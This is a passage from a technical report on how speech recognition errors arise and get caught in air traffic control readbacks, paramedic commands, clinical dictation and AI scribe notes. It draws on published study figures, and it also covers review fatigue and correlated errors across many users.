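*Making grounding decisions*, the thesis chapter with the full derivation, makes two assumptions that a safety application can't rely on. The model treats a value as accepted only if the user confirms it, and assigns no penalty when a user confirms a wrong value by mistake. It also assumes that a question works equally well no matter how often the system has asked before.

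### What people say when the system is wrong

Testers can measure how often asking users to confirm a value reveals an error. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, did this with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Over 449 sessions, the system asked 1,438 explicit questions such as "Did you say 10 a.m.?" When the value was wrong, 72% of users' replies contained a "no" or similar word. In most of the other replies, users repeated the right value or tried to move on to something else. Users did not try to correct 10% of the wrong values.

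The recognizer then had to understand the reply, and it sometimes turned "yes" or "no" into a similar-sounding word such as "this" or "small". This is what it heard:

| Value in the question | "Yes" | "No" | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1,159 questions) | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| Wrong (279 questions) | 1% | 61% | 38% |

How many errors get through depends on how the system treats a reply it recognizes as "something else". A system that cancels a command only when it recognizes "no" lets through 39% of the wrong values. Requiring a recognized "yes" before acting reduces this to 1%, but it also blocks 13% of the correct values, so users have to try again. The extra attempts are worthwhile when the value is a dose. Changing how the system treats unclear replies can therefore help more than a moderately better recognizer.

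Implicit confirmation did much worse. RoomLine might say "starting at 2 p.m. … until what time?" and continue. In 118 of 229 cases with a wrong value (51.5%), users didn't correct it in their next reply. They corrected 49 of these errors later, nearly all of which would have stopped them from getting the right room. They never corrected another 14 that would also have stopped them from getting it. Users ignored the remaining 55, which made no difference to the booking.

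This behavior is sensible when booking a room but a bad sign for medical records. A wrong allergy doesn't interfere with what the paramedic is doing at that moment, and the harm comes later, to someone who wasn't part of the conversation.

RoomLine also treated the lack of an objection as evidence that a value was correct. Unless it recognized a "no" or a new value after an implicit confirmation, it raised the old value's confidence score to 0.95. In the many cases where users let a wrong value pass, this rule could raise that value's score. Bohus replaced the rule with a statistical model trained on annotated conversations to estimate how much each kind of reply should change the probability that the value was correct. The model made conversations more efficient and more successful. A simpler precaution is to leave the score unchanged when the user says nothing about the value.

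### How a confirmation fails

People can say "yes" to a wrong value out of habit. Only 1% of RoomLine's users did so. For comparison, Bohus cites an earlier study of a Dutch train timetable service, where the figure was 6%. Both systems made many errors. In RoomLine, 19% of explicit questions contained a wrong value, so users had a reason to listen. If a recognizer gets 99% of doses right, a nurse hears 99 correct questions for each wrong one and may well start saying "yes" before the question ends. RoomLine's figures probably overstate how well questions would work in such a system.

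Unnecessary confirmation questions waste time and make the necessary ones less effective, so it makes sense to save explicit questions for commands that are hard to undo. For the most dangerous commands, the system can ask the user to give a key detail again instead of just agreeing, for example by having a nurse re-enter the dose on a keypad. Pressing a button to confirm can become a habit, just as saying "yes" can, but noise can't cause the system to misrecognize it.

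Both the recognizer and the person checking its output can confuse values that sound alike. If the recognizer writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and asks "Fifty milligrams?", a nurse in a noisy room may hear the number they expect. "Five zero milligrams" is harder to mishear. Asking the nurse to repeat the number may not help, because the recognizer could confuse the same two words again. In a flight-booking example from Bohus, the system asks "Did you say Boston?" and, after the reply, assigns Aspen a probability of 0.42 and Austin 0.23. "Austin or Aspen?" would be a better next question than "Aspen?", and showing a button for each city would be better still.

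A confirmation question also can't reveal an error in anything it leaves out. If the system asks "Two milligrams?", the user can't tell whether it heard the right drug, and even "Morphine, two milligrams?" leaves the route unchecked. The confirmation should include every item on the application's list of critical words, which is a reason to show it on a screen when the command is long.

The system must also base its confirmation question on the action it is about to take, not the transcript. If the recognizer correctly writes "metoprolol" but a language model enters metformin, a speaker asked to confirm the transcript will correctly say "yes", and the wrong drug will go into the record.

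### Readback in air traffic control

In aviation, a pilot must repeat the safety-related parts of a controller's instructions, including every command that changes the aircraft's altitude, speed or direction, rather than just answer "yes". This lets the controller hear and correct a mishearing.

This works only if the controller notices the difference. Helmke and colleagues cite studies from 1993 and 1994 in which controllers caught about 90% of wrong readbacks en route, 63% in towers and 50% in radar approach. If pilots get 15 of 1,000 readbacks wrong, controllers at these rates would miss 1.5 of them en route, about 5.5 in towers and 7.5 in approach. The studies are more than 30 years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular control room today, but they show that the same procedure can work much better in one job than in another. One likely reason is the number of radio messages,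 since controllers seem to miss more errors when messages come more often.

Expectation can mislead both the pilot and the controller. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a pilot asks to fly to the point "alfa kilo india" and the controller clears the aircraft to "alfa kilo charlie". The pilot reads back the requested point, and the controller answers "roger alfa kilo india". It isn't clear from the conversation whether the controller has agreed to a change or missed an error.

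A readback can also have the right content but come from the wrong aircraft. According to studies that Helmke and colleagues cite, pilots answered a message meant for another aircraft in 0.2% to 0.8% of cases, and the people involved noticed only 39% of these. Callsigns would reveal the mix-up, but 42% of wrong readbacks had an incomplete callsign or none, so people, like machines, sometimes confirm only part of a message.

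Readback also checks only whether the pilot heard the controller correctly. A perfect readback of flight level 240 doesn't reveal that the recognizer has put 250 on the radar label. To catch that error, the system would have to compare the label with the pilot's words.

Most missed errors have no serious consequences. The 2021 paper cites a calculation of one runway incursion (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it shouldn't be) for every 163,000 hearback errors. An automatic monitor therefore has to find rare errors, most of them harmless, without distracting the controller from the traffic.

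### Two ways to detect a wrong readback

In 2021, the HAAWAII project set targets of detecting at least half of all wrong readbacks and keeping false alarms to about 10% of all alarms.

Comparing the words directly doesn't work. A controller may say "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and the pilot "one eighteen seven", which is the same radio frequency. Pilots also change the order of the items and leave out units. The project's rule-based detector therefore compares commands. It works roughly like this:

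1. The recognizer transcribes both speakers, and a second program turns the words into commands with a callsign, type, value and any conditions.
2. When the controller gives a command that needs a readback, the detector starts to wait for a reply from that aircraft.
3. It compares the reply with the command. A missing "flight level" is acceptable, but "left" instead of "right" is an error.
4. If the reply is incomplete, or none comes within a set time such as 30 seconds, it reports a missing readback.
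5. If the controller corrects the pilot, it cancels the warning.

The project's idea was a yellow light that would turn red only if the controller didn't react within a few seconds. Controllers who caught the error themselves would then see only a brief yellow light.

The learned detector uses a neural network instead of such rules. The network processes the controller's and pilot's words together and classifies the readback as correct or as containing one of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong altitude. It also marks the words that don't match. Real errors are too rare for training, so Helmke and colleagues made 129,000 examples by filling in new values in about 37,000 real transmissions. In 79,000 of these examples, they put a similar but wrong value in the pilot's readback.

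The learned detector found 98.1% of the errors in artificial examples made in the same way, but only 43% of those in real traffic. Part of the drop occurred because about half of the real errors were missing readbacks, and the team had trained the detector only on incorrect readbacks. Recognition errors and unusual wording probably account for much of the rest. The result on artificial errors did not predict how the detector would perform in service.

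The project then combined the two. The rule-based detector runs first, and when it reports a wrong readback, the learned detector confirms or rejects the warning.

### Reconciling the published results

For recognized speech, HAAWAII's publications report detection rates between 43% and 83% and false alarm rates between 11% and 78%. The rates vary with the detector and the test. "False alarm rate" here means the share of alarms that are false. Many other fields use the term for a very different number, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

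The following counts come from Helmke and colleagues:

| Test | Detector | Errors found | False alarms | Share of errors found | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged trials | Combined | 42 of 51 | 6 | 82% | 13% |
| Real traffic | Combined | 71 of 87 | 145 | 82% | 67% |
| Real traffic | Rule-based alone | 72 of 87 | 163 | 83% | 69% |
| Real traffic | Learned alone | 37 of 87 | 133 | 43% | 78% |

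The paper's abstract reports 80% detection and 11% false alarms for the staged trials, but its counts and conclusion give 82% and 13%. The project's official report on CORDIS, *Highly Automated Air Traffic Controller Workstations with Artificial Intelligence Integration*, gives the combined result on real traffic as 82% and 67%. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, list these results alongside those of the learned detector without the rules, 43% and 78%. Adding the learned detector to the rules removed 18 false alarms but caught one fewer real error.

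The combined detector found the same share of errors in both tests. The share of alarms that were false differed because errors were far more common in the staged trials. In those trials, six Icelandic controllers played the controllers and pilots, and 51 of 76 readbacks were wrong. In the real traffic, 87 of 2,200 exchanges contained an error.

The detector raised false alarms for a larger share of correct readbacks in the staged trials than in real traffic, although anyone who compared only 13% with 67% would conclude the opposite. It raised 6 for 25 correct readbacks (24%) in the staged trials and 145 for about 2,113 exchanges without an error (6.9%) in real traffic. The organizers had chosen difficult examples for the staged trials, which may explain the higher rate.

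The 82% detection rate on real traffic may be too high. The team searched the recordings automatically for possible errors and then had people check the candidates, so the count of 87 leaves out any errors the search missed.

Nobody has shown that the detector finds more errors than controllers do on the same traffic, or that controllers with the detector miss fewer than controllers without it. Jameel and Helmke compare the detector's 82% with a human detection rate of 40% to 60%, but their recordings came from Icelandic en route control, and the human rate for en route control in the older studies was 90%. The human studies also used other recordings and may have counted errors differently.

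### How few false alarms are acceptable

The share of false alarms in service follows from three numbers: the share of readbacks that are wrong (e), the share of these that the detector finds (d), and the share of correct readbacks that set off an alarm (f):

share of alarms that are false = (1 − e) × f / [ e × d + (1 − e) × f ]

Take 1,000 readbacks with 15 errors and a detector that finds 80% of them, which gives 12 real alarms. For 11% of all alarms to be false, the detector can raise only about 1.5 false ones, because 1.5 out of 13.5 is 11%. It has 985 correct readbacks on which to make these mistakes, so it must get more than 99.8% of them right. The two rates measured above lead to a very different result:

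| Correct readbacks that set off an alarm | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (needed for an 11% share) | 1.5 | 12 | 11% |
| 6.9% (HAAWAII, real traffic) | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| 24% (HAAWAII, staged trials) | 236 | 12 | 95% |

The share of false alarms for real traffic is 85% instead of the published 67% because this example has 15 errors per 1,000 readbacks, whereas the Icelandic recordings had about 40 per 1,000 exchanges. The same detector will produce a larger share of false alarms where errors are rarer.

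In the 7.7 hours of speech from Iceland, the combined detector raised 216 alarms, or 28 per hour of speech, about 19 of them false. This rate excludes the pauses between messages, so there would be fewer alarms per hour on duty. Still, Helmke and colleagues expect controllers to start ignoring a system that distracts them too often.

Better speech recognition alone wouldn't solve the problem. The rule-based detector raised 163 false alarms when it worked from recognized text, 113 from perfect transcripts, and only 19 from commands that people had extracted by hand. Most false alarms therefore came from the program that turns words into commands. Recognition errors did more to hide real mistakes. The detector found 82 of these with perfect transcripts and 72 with recognized text.

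The 2021 paper shows why a detector should drop the comparison when it is in doubt. If 2% of readbacks are wrong, a system that understands both speakers in only half of all exchanges, but extracts a wrong command from either speaker in just 0.1%, has a false share of 8.9%. A system that understands 98% and extracts a wrong command in 0.6% has a false share of 23.1%. Dropping doubtful comparisons means the detector will miss some errors, but the controller is still listening for them.

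Some alarms are correct by the rules but no use to anyone. A pilot who reads back the wrong frequency will often notice the mistake when nobody answers there, and a controller may accept a slightly different speed, but a turn in the wrong direction needs immediate correction. According to CORDIS, the next step is therefore to find out which alarms help controllers, before trying to lower the false alarm rate. In the meantime, the project suggests using the detector on recordings, where it can pick out exchanges for experts to check. A false alarm then takes about a minute of an expert's time and doesn't distract anyone who is directing aircraft.

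### A language model that checks readbacks

A newer system, *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a large language model. A small trained classifier first labels each exchange as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or as not a readback. The language model, Qwen3-14B, receives this label along with labelled examples of similar instructions. It identifies the purpose and values of both messages, compares them and gives a final label with an explanation. If it finds an error, a simple program suggests the correct readback.

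SCOPE labelled 91.05% of 1,140 test exchanges correctly, compared with 87.02% for the small classifier alone. The improvement was greatest for incorrect readbacks, from 72.39% to 91.05%. A single wrong digit can be the only difference in these exchanges, so comparing the values step by step seems to help.

The correct readbacks in the test data are real ones from Chinese air traffic control, but Deng and colleagues made the faulty ones by changing values, removing items or altering the wording. HAAWAII's learned detector did very well on this kind of data before it failed on more than half of the errors in real traffic. SCOPE also worked from transcripts made by trained controllers, so the test doesn't include the recognition errors that hid some of the wrong readbacks in Iceland.

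Only 48% of the test exchanges were correct readbacks, so the 91% accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms. If SCOPE found 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct readbacks, 1,000 readbacks with 15 errors would produce 13 or 14 real alarms and 49 false ones. For only 11% of its alarms to be false, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 547 correct readbacks. The whole test set had only 547, too few to show that SCOPE meets this standard.

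The correction rate of 96.63% is less impressive than it sounds, because the program copies the controller's instruction and moves the callsign to the end. Once SCOPE has found an error, that correction will nearly always be right. The rate also leaves out unnecessary corrections of correct readbacks. The results list 284 incorrect readbacks, but the test set contains 268.

SCOPE did far better than a rule-based method that labelled only 26% of exchanges correctly. SCOPE's developers attribute this method to HAAWAII's 2021 paper, but it measures how many short strings of characters the two messages share. HAAWAII's own detector compares commands instead, because its developers had found comparing words ineffective. The test therefore doesn't show whether SCOPE or HAAWAII's detector is better.

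Speed is also a constraint. With a smaller language model, SCOPE was 88.07% accurate and needed 3.17 seconds per exchange, which Deng and colleagues compare with an average of 4.7 seconds before the aircraft responds. That leaves about 1.5 seconds for the recognizer to do its part and for the controller to notice the alarm, understand it and call the pilot. An alarm could still stop a climb to the wrong level, because the climb takes much longer, but it probably couldn't stop an aircraft from starting a wrong turn.

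## Correcting and reviewing transcripts while busy

A paramedic who says "morphine 2 mg" and sees "morphine 20 mg" on the tablet has to fix it, probably while wearing gloves and watching a patient. Every way to correct an error occupies the voice, eyes or hands, and some are likely to repeat the error.

### Ways to repair an error

| Method | What it takes up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saying it again | Voice, then eyes or ears to check the result | The cause of the first error is usually still there |
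| Spelling | Voice, for longer | Many letter names sound alike |
| Choosing from alternatives | Eyes and one finger | The right one may not be on the list |
| Editing by hand | Eyes and hands | Slow on a small screen, and people mistype |
| Switching to another input, such as a keypad or barcode scanner | Eyes and one hand | Needs equipment within reach |

Most people try saying it again first, and it works less often than they expect. If a recognizer gets 5% of commands wrong, a repetition might seem to have a 95% chance of success. That would be true only if every command were equally difficult. Suppose a crew gives 1,000 commands, of which 900 are easy for the recognizer (1% wrong) and 100 are hard (41% wrong). That makes 9 + 41 = 50 errors, or 5%. If the crew now repeats those 50 commands under the same conditions, the expected number of errors is

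0.01 × 9 + 0.41 × 41 ≈ 17

so about a third of the repetitions fail. The recognizer is no worse than before, but most of the commands that need repeating are hard ones. The siren is still on, the speaker has the same accent, and a drug name that was rare in the training data is still rare.

People also tend to slow down, leave gaps between words and stress every syllable when they repeat themselves, which researchers call hyperarticulation. It can make a weak consonant easier to hear, such as the "n" at the end of "fifteen". But recognizers are trained mostly on fluent speech, and after a long gap the software may treat half a command as complete. Testers can capture hyperarticulation by deliberately showing a wrong result and recording the speaker's next attempt, since a speaker who calmly reads each test phrase twice won't produce it.

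The recognizer can correct errors more reliably by keeping track of what the user has rejected. If it gave "five" a probability of 0.55 and "four" 0.43, and the user says that "five" is wrong, the probability of "four" rises to 0.43 / (1 − 0.55), or about 96%. If it doesn't rule out "five", it may well choose it again.

When a speaker repeats a phrase to correct the recognizer, other people hear it too. A controller can't repeat "descend flight level two four zero" for this purpose, because the pilot would hear it as another instruction. In an ambulance, a colleague who hears a dose repeated might take it for a second order, and the system might add a second entry to the record. Spoken corrections therefore need their own wording, such as "change dose to two milligrams", and the system must replace the old entry.

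Spelling helps with names, but "p" and "c" sound alike in noise, and those letters distinguish metoprolol from metoclopramide, a drug for nausea. The spelling alphabet ("papa", "charlie") solves this but takes longer. If the system can check a drug list, it needs only the first five letters to tell these two apart.

Choosing the right value from a list is quicker than repeating it aloud if the list usually contains it. Suppose choosing takes 3 seconds, the list contains the right value 80% of the time, and typing takes 10 seconds when it doesn't. The average is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 seconds. A 4-second repetition that fails a third of the time, followed by typing, takes about 7.3 seconds on average. Unlike repetition, though, a list carries the risk that a hurried user in a moving vehicle may tap the wrong line, and a driver shouldn't be reading a list at all.

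The noise or accent that caused a recognition error doesn't affect a keypad or barcode scanner. A sensible rule is to allow one repetition and then offer another input method. If nothing depends on the text right away, the crew can also postpone the correction by saying "check this later", provided the system stores the time and audio and doesn't treat the entry as final.

### Dictation with and without a transcriptionist

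Many hospitals used to leave the repair to a professional. A doctor dictated, a recognizer produced a draft, a medical transcriptionist corrected it while listening to the recording, and the doctor read and signed the result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured what each step achieved. They took 217 notes that 144 doctors at two US health care organizations had dictated in 2016, made their own careful transcript of each recording, and compared it with all three versions of the note:

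| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit. The transcriptionists' edits cut these errors by 91%, and the doctors' review then roughly halved the number left.

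Some errors got past both the transcriptionist and the doctor. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning only when needed. The recognizer dropped "PRN" and nobody restored it, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours whether or not it was needed. In another error, "groin mass" became "grown mass" and was never corrected.

The doctors didn't always read the drafts closely. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, the draft contained a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Doctors signed 16 of the 217 notes with the question marks still in place, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Delays in signing probably made this worse. Doctors took more than 23 hours to sign half the notes, and 146 days to sign one.

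Without the transcriptionist, the doctor has to correct the 468 significant errors alone. If doctors again removed only half, about 240 would remain, more than one per note and 11 times as many as the signed notes actually contained. They would probably remove more, because many errors in a raw draft are obvious, such as one that turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated". Today's recognizers also make fewer mistakes than those of 2016. But doctors have to find time for the work the transcriptionist used to do.

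Older studies found more errors when doctors edited their own speech recognition text than when they typed or used conventional dictation. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian emergency department study by Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, in which documents made with speech recognition had 4.3 times as many errors as those made with keyboard and mouse. They also cite Basma and colleagues, who found major errors in 23% of breast imaging reports made with speech recognition and in 4% of conventionally dictated ones. Zhou's group had earlier measured 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, about the same rate as in the notes that a transcriptionist had edited.

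### Errors that survive proofreading

Radiology departments are a good place to study what people miss in their own reports, because senior doctors check trainees' work. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked every word that senior radiologists at University Hospital Basel changed in 78,625 reports. The trainees had dictated the reports with speech recognition, gone through the cases with a supervisor and corrected the text before handing it in.

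The seniors still changed an average of 4.1 words per report. They edited each of the words "right", "left", "one" and "none" about once in every 9 to 14 reports, and together these edits made up 8% to 10% of all changes. Vosshenrich and colleagues attribute the swaps of "left" and "right" to the trainees, and those of "one" and "none" to unnoticed recognition errors. The German words for "one" and "none", "eine" and "keine", differ only by the initial "k".

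Not every such edit repaired an error, because "eine" also means "a" and a senior might add or delete it just to reword a sentence. The count also leaves out errors the seniors missed. It is still strong evidence that authors often miss short words that reverse a finding when they check their own text.

Some of the Basel sections used templates with ready-made headings and normal findings. In the findings, the seniors changed 0.2 words per report when a template was used and 2.0 when the report was free-form. The sections that used templates also examine different parts of the body from those that didn't, so the template may not explain the whole difference. The four problem words appeared just as often with templates as without, which makes sense because the person dictating still has to say which side the fracture is on.

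### Checking a note that nobody dictated

Doctors who dictate know what each sentence should say, but an ambient scribe uses a language model to write the sentences, so doctors have to check them against their memory of the conversation.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint) but then chose a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the splint had been applied. This kind of error can happen even if the recognizer gets every word right, and the reader will notice it only if they remember that the doctor changed their mind.

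Doctors who check a scribe's notes from memory may remember less than they used to. A review described in the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* argues that taking notes by hand helps clinicians to reason and reflect, and that using a scribe instead can reduce their recall. The scribe would then introduce errors and also make them harder for the doctor to detect. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease et al., 2026), a survey of British general practitioners, found clear gains in efficiency but concerns about accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations, where doctors also have the most to remember.

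The rules nevertheless rely entirely on this check. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record. Omissions are the hardest errors to find by reading. According to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, the Medical Protection Society, which advises and defends doctors, also considers them responsible for omissions of potentially relevant information.

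AI scribes make errors that doctors need to catch when they review the notes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of government-recommended scribes on two simulated consultations. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. Two consultations are too few to establish an error rate, and the tests did not measure how well doctors check the notes.

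The best evidence that errors get past doctors comes from patients. In July 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 personal stories. It reports several cases in which the patient noticed an error that the professional had missed. In one, the summary contained a wrong diagnosis. The patient, who worked in health care, recognized the mistake. Staff called it a typo, but the patient eventually got it corrected.

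*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists more cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the nerves' protective coating, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient learned of a disease that the test hadn't found. One note replaced a drug with another of a similar name, a second left out the advice to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a third included an instruction for the patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

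People with a bad experience are more likely to send in a story, so the 44 stories can't show how common these errors are. One patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer errors than clinicians taking their own notes. The stories do show that doctors can approve notes that contain errors.

Patients know which drugs they take, what they are allergic to and what they told the doctor, so they would find the Prozac entry odd, but few could tell that a laboratory value is wrong. To catch an error, they also have to see the note and know that it needs checking. Of 2,795 people in the poll who had recently had an appointment, nearly 90% weren't aware that a scribe was used, though in many cases there may not have been one.

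Many participants in the University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* wanted to review or sign off AI-generated notes, and some wanted to see what the doctor had changed. Having patients sign off full notes could create a lot of extra work for a practice. Patients could instead confirm a short list of drugs, allergies and next steps before leaving, when they can correct errors from their own knowledge and the doctor still remembers the conversation.

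### Wrong values left on the radar

The data from air traffic control are better, because researchers can compare every spoken command with the label on the screen. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) reports on trials in which 12 Austrian controllers guided simulated arrivals into Vienna. Each controller worked two 35-minute runs with speech recognition and two with the mouse alone.

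With speech recognition, the new values appeared in purple on the aircraft's label. The controller could accept them with a click, reject them or correct them. If the controller did nothing, the system accepted them after ten seconds.

| | Speech recognition | Mouse only |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for the labels | 6,400 | 6,320 |
| Wrong or missing at the end | 219 (3.4%) | 617 (9.8%) |
| Time spent clicking | 405 seconds | 12,700 seconds |

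The recognizer had failed to fill in 7.5% of the commands correctly, or about 480. Controllers fixed only about half of these. That sounds alarming until one looks at the second column, where the same controllers left almost three times as many labels wrong or incomplete when they did everything by hand. (The paper prints 11.6% for manual entry, but 617 of 6,320 is 9.8%. Another account of the same trials puts the reduction at about half rather than two thirds.)

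However, the totals combine wrong values with missing ones, and Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe the label errors mainly as missing input. If speech recognition leaves fewer blanks but adds plausible wrong values, the 219 errors could be more dangerous than they appear from the totals.

The ten-second rule is suspect for the same reason. In heavy traffic, the controller and pilots were talking 70% of the time, so the controller can easily go ten seconds without looking at the label. Accepted values turn light green. If values accepted by the timer look the same as those the controller confirmed, the controller can't tell which ones nobody has checked. Using a different color for the timer's values would be an easy way to distinguish them.

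The 31-fold saving in clicking time also overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the time spent looking. Helmke's reported saving of more than a third is more realistic because it includes verification.

### Why review weakens as accuracy rises

People tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is rare, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. Proofreaders face the same problem when a recognizer is very accurate, because errors are rare and it's natural to read faster after a hundred correct notes.

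Spending little time on review is also reasonable, at least from the point of view of a doctor with patients waiting. The notes in Zhou's study had about 500 words each, which take two minutes to read at 250 words per minute, so reading all 217 would take a little over seven hours. At that speed, a doctor would come across a significant error about once a minute in the raw drafts, but only once every 11 minutes after transcriptionists had corrected them. Since the doctors removed only half of the remaining errors, each removal would have taken about 22 minutes of reading.

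The dictation study is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The errors left after a transcriptionist's edit are both rarer and harder to spot, and the doctors may have had less practice at editing. The radar trials don't settle the question either, because each controller used the system for little more than an hour, which is too short to reveal habits that take months to form.

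What matters for safety is the number of errors that remain after review. If e is the number of notes with a serious error and d is the share of these that reviewers catch,

remaining = e × (1 − d)

Three invented recognizers show what can happen to 1,000 notes:

| | Old recognizer | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% | 20% |
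| Errors that remain | 40 | 48 | 16 |

The better recognizer makes 60% fewer errors, but more errors reach the patient's record because reviewers check less carefully. The much better one is safer than the old one even if nobody reviews its notes, since it makes only 20 errors in total, while 40 of the old one's errors get past reviewers. A moderate improvement therefore calls for more caution, and a hospital that upgrades its scribe should measure how many errors its doctors still catch. It can do this by putting known errors into simulated consultations and counting how many the doctors correct.

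### Making review easier

Highlighting doubtful words directs the reader's attention to them, and away from everything else. Suppose doctors catch 50% of errors without highlighting. With it, they catch 90% of the highlighted errors but only 20% of the others, because they skim the plain text. If the software highlights 70% of the errors, the doctors now catch

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%

which is a clear gain. If it highlights only 40% of them, the result is 48%, slightly worse than no highlighting at all. With these numbers, the software has to mark at least 43% of the errors to do any good. Since the marks usually depend on confidence scores, the errors most likely to stay unmarked are the fluent, plausible ones that the reader also finds hardest to see.

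Even clearly marked errors can go uncorrected. In Zhou's study, some doctors signed without resolving conspicuous question marks in the text. For a missing dose or allergy, the software can block signing until someone fills the gap. If it does this for every doubtful word, people will click through the warnings to finish.

Listening to the recording can settle what the speaker said, which rereading the text can't. It would have restored the lost "PRN". But the dictations in Zhou's study lasted almost six minutes on average, about three times as long as it takes to read the note. Short clips are more practical. If clicking on a dose plays the five seconds around it, a doctor can check ten critical items in less than a minute. However, an allergy missing from the text has no entry to click on. The service also has to store recordings of patients for as long as the doctor may need them. In air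 traffic control, a controller can't listen to a replay while pilots are calling.

When reviewers have little attention to spare, they use it best by checking only the critical fields, which in a radiology report would include the side and every "no" or "none". The Basel figures support this but also show its limit, because about nine tenths of the seniors' edits involved other words. A reader who checks only filled fields also won't notice that a migraine prescription has been left out. The form should therefore require an answer for follow-up and allergies, even if it is "none discussed".

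Some checks don't need the user's attention until something is wrong. Software could compare the side named in a radiology report with the side on the original request. For radar labels, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues suggest a comparison with Mode S data, which an aircraft's transponder sends to the ground and which can include the altitude the pilot has selected. If the label shows 250 and the pilot has set 240, the system can alert the controller. It can't determine whether the recognizer or the pilot got the number wrong, but the controller needs to know in both cases. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues consider this kind of check more promising than trying to raise the recognition rate from 92.5% to 95% or 99.9%.

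## Errors shared by many users at once

A speech recognizer that confuses two drug names can do so in every hospital that uses it, whereas a nurse who confuses them does so on one ward, and a colleague on the next shift may well hear them correctly. Safety engineers call the recognizer's mistake a common-cause error, meaning an error that affects many users or several safeguards at once because they share a component or a weakness.

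### What the users share

Every copy of a model contains the same learned numbers, so the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Speakers differ, but those with similar accents pronounce words in similar ways, and *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (2023) found that recognition errors follow these patterns. A drug name that hardly appeared in the training data is more likely to be misrecognized, whoever says it.

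Products with different names may also be built on the same model, as many recognizers are built on Whisper. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of hand-labelled hallucinations, three versions of Whisper tended to hallucinate the same texts, with similarity scores above 0.84. Models from other families often produced similar hallucinations too, though one was a clear outlier.

Models from different developers can learn the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data. For example, if a widely used public dataset contains a wrong transcript, every model trained on it can learn the same wrong word.

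Human mishearing varies more from person to person, but people's errors aren't independent either. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) found that speakers who were hard for a recognizer were usually hard for professional transcribers too, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 in two collections of phone calls. Mumbling and bad lines affect every listener. Timing is a clearer difference. An update can make a recognizer start confusing "four" and "five" for many users at once, whereas a hospital's nurses won't all start making that mistake on the same morning.

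### How correlation changes the number of errors

Suppose 1,000 ambulance crews each dictate one drug name a day, and each has a 1% chance of getting the wrong drug in the record. On average there are 10 errors a day, whether or not the crews' errors are connected, but a connection changes how far a single day's total can differ from that average.

The correlation r measures this connection. It is 0 if one crew's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if all crews go wrong together. For N users with error probability p, each user adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the daily total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of users adds r × p(1 − p). The sum is

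variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

and its square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average:

| Correlation | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |

A correlation of 0.01 between crews' errors would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two crews. Across 1,000 crews, however, it more than triples the standard deviation of the total number of errors, because the small correlation adds up over nearly half a million pairs.

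The standard deviation doesn't tell a service what a bad day looks like. Two very different patterns both have an average of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 32:

| Pattern | Errors on an ordinary day | Errors on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A troublesome group of words | 0 | 109 | 1 in 11 |
| A complete breakdown | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

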